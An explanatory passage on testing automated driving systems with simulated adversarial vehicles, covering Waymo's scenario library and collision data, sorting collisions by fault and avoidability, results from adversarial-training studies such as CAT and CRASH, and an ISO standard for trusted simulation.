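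Even a library of this size had large gaps. When a human test driver takes over on the road, Waymo simulates what the ADS would have done without the takeover. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 collisions from these simulations in which the ADS was responding to another road user. The library had no scenario for 106 of them, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

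An adversarial search could fill some of these gaps, but Kusano and colleagues point out that such a search gives each software version different scenarios, which makes versions hard to compare. A developer can use a search to find new scenarios and a fixed set to compare versions.

How much attention other drivers' mistakes deserve depends partly on how often they cause crashes with robotaxis. Waymo's record for 2019 covers 6.1 million miles and 47 contacts, including 18 actual ones and 29 from simulations run after a test driver took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that these simulations sometimes had to model other road users' reactions, so the total is partly an estimate. Neither that total nor Waymo's current headline crash rates separate crashes by who hit whom.

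### Crashes that no response could prevent

Developers can learn only so much from other drivers' mistakes. A crash that no response could prevent, as in the 1-metre cut-in, doesn't separate a good ADS from a bad one. For this reason, Kusano and colleagues see little use in adding many scenarios in which NIEON can't avoid a crash, or many in which it avoids one easily.

The researchers also check whether each group of scenarios can distinguish good reactions from bad ones. They run the NIEON driver model with several reaction times and test whether its failure rates differ by more than chance would explain. If the rates don't, they add scenarios to the group. Developers who test with adversarial vehicles could use the same check, which a set of 1-metre cut-ins would fail.

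Impact speed can still distinguish two systems that have the same number of collisions. Suppose an ego vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and an attacker travelling at 10 metres per second cuts in 20 metres ahead. The ego vehicle would need a gap of 25 metres to avoid a collision, even if it braked instantly. An ADS that starts braking after 0.25 seconds hits the attacker at a closing speed of 12.6 metres per second. One that starts after 0.75 seconds hits it at 17.9 metres per second, with twice the crash energy.

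Waymo's test estimates the chance of serious injury from the details of the impact, and counts a collision between vehicles as a serious injury event if that chance is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most pedestrians and cyclists and 1.5% for child pedestrians. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the crash data used to make them, but with them the ADS gets credit for braking even when it still hits something.

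Braking helps much less when an attacker steers into the doors of an ego vehicle that has no room to move away, because it may hardly change the force of the impact. Scanlon and colleagues likewise judged that neither careful driving nor an emergency manoeuvre would have helped in the three crashes where another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind.

### Sorting collisions by fault and avoidability

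A developer can keep all the collisions and sort them by whether the adversarial vehicle was at fault under traffic law and whether a reference driver would have avoided the crash.

| | Reference driver avoids the crash | Reference driver crashes too |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker not at fault** | The ADS failed in ordinary driving. Fix the fault. | Unclear. Rerun the scenario with an earlier handover. |
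| **Attacker at fault** | The ADS failed to handle someone else's mistake. Fix the fault. | No evidence that the ADS fell below the standard. Compare impact speed and injury risk. |

An ADS that drives into a stationary queue belongs in the top left cell. Few people would dispute that result, whichever rule they use to assign responsibility. The 10-metre cut-in belongs in the bottom left cell if the attacker broke the law by cutting in so close. Both left-hand cells contain attributable collisions as Xiao and colleagues define them.

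Collisions in the top right need the most care, because a late handover can make the ADS appear blameless when it made a mistake, such as changing lanes into an attacker that is driving normally. If an earlier handover prevents the crash, the collision belongs in the top left.

The side attack and the 5-metre cut-in usually belong in the bottom-right cell, and a more aggressive attacker will mostly add collisions there. The developer can still check whether the ADS braked or moved into an empty lane in these collisions.

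In each of Waymo's four junction collisions, another vehicle turned left across the ADS's path, and drivers who do that normally have to give way. NIEON also crashed in all four, so none is attributable to the ADS. Sorted this way, all four would probably belong in the bottom right, and a count of attributable collisions would be zero. That count would leave out a difference between the two drivers, since the ADS had a lower estimated injury risk than NIEON in each crash.

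### Training on generated attacks

Attacks used for training should be judged differently, by how the ADS drives afterwards. The ADS learns almost nothing from an attack that hits the ego vehicle whatever the ADS does, since every action gets the same penalty. If it can escape an attack only by keeping away from other vehicles, it may learn to drive too cautiously.

Suppose a driving policy earns 10 points for passing a slower vehicle, loses 50 for a crash and gets nothing for staying behind. Passing is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below one in six. If half the vehicles ram it when it tries to pass during training, the policy will learn to stay behind, and may do the same in ordinary traffic.

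Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence of this in *CAT* (short for Closed-loop Adversarial Training, and unrelated to Waymo's test). They trained a policy by reinforcement learning on 400 recorded scenes and tested it on another 100. For each attack, a traffic model generates 32 paths for one vehicle. The program chooses a path that a driver could plausibly take and that would probably hit the ego vehicle, based on the ego vehicle's last five drives through the scene. The attacks therefore change as the policy improves.

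Zhang and colleagues compared this method with training on the original scenes, on attacks prepared in advance and on attacks produced by handwritten rules:

| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT's attacks | Route completed, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
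| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Training with CAT reduced crashes in recorded traffic with almost no loss of progress. Training against rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the car completed about 10 percentage points less of its route, and Zhang and colleagues call this policy over-conservative. The rule-based attacks hardly helped after adjusting for distance. Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed gives roughly 0.27 crashes per full route after training on the original scenes, 0.25 after rule-based attacks and 0.19 after CAT.

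This supports the worry about overcaution but doesn't prove it. Cars that leave the road also complete less of their route, and the published averages don't distinguish them from cars that stop too readily. The rule-based attacks may also differ from CAT's in ways besides plausibility. Two rows list identical figures for route completion under attack, including the margin of error, which may be a copying error.

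Poor attacks can do other harm. STRIVE's tuned planner became too aggressive in ordinary scenes, and Kim and Choi's controller crashed more often after training on Adv-BMT's scenarios. Training on well-chosen attacks can help a great deal, as ScenePilot's results suggest, but developers should always test the policy in ordinary traffic afterwards and measure its progress as well as its crashes.

Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) did not include such a test in *CRASH*. They trained an attacker and an ego vehicle in turn for five rounds on a simulated two-lane motorway. The attacker earned most of its reward from hitting the ego vehicle, regardless of fault. In an early trial, attackers that started behind the ego vehicle quickly learned to speed up and rear-end it.

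When the ego vehicle trained only against the newest attacker, it lost its ability to handle the older ones. Its final version crashed in 20% of runs against the newest attacker and in 58% to 62% against the previous four. Training against randomly chosen past attackers worked better, reducing the average crash rate from 64% to 38%. Choosing stronger attackers more often brought no improvement, as the average went from 56% to 58%.

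Kulkarni and colleagues measured crashes only against their own attackers, so their results don't show whether the ego vehicle became safer or just overly cautious. They also don't report how many of the remaining crashes were avoidable. They acknowledge that some collisions are more informative than others, and plan to reward attackers for failures in which the ego vehicle is clearly at fault.

### What the new simulation standard covers

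All these results depend on the simulator. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out how to judge whether a simulator can be trusted for safety tests. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026), the assessment covers the simulator's performance and how developers built and use it. Manufacturers can use the document to support their evidence under UN Regulation 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

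The standard gives little direct guidance on which attacks a developer should choose, since an accurate simulator can reproduce an unavoidable 1-metre cut-in. ISO (2025) describes a different standard, ISO 34505, as covering how to evaluate test cases, for example by a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. Considering frequency would count against attacks that hardly ever happen on real roads, while using criticality alone would favour the 1-metre cut-in.

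The simulator's quality affects how a developer sorts the collisions, as the braking limit did for the 3-metre cut-in. Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one. A plain collision count from such a simulator is unlikely to make the ADS look safer than it is. But a simulator with weak brakes could favour the ADS in a test of attributable collisions, because the reference driver might crash as well.
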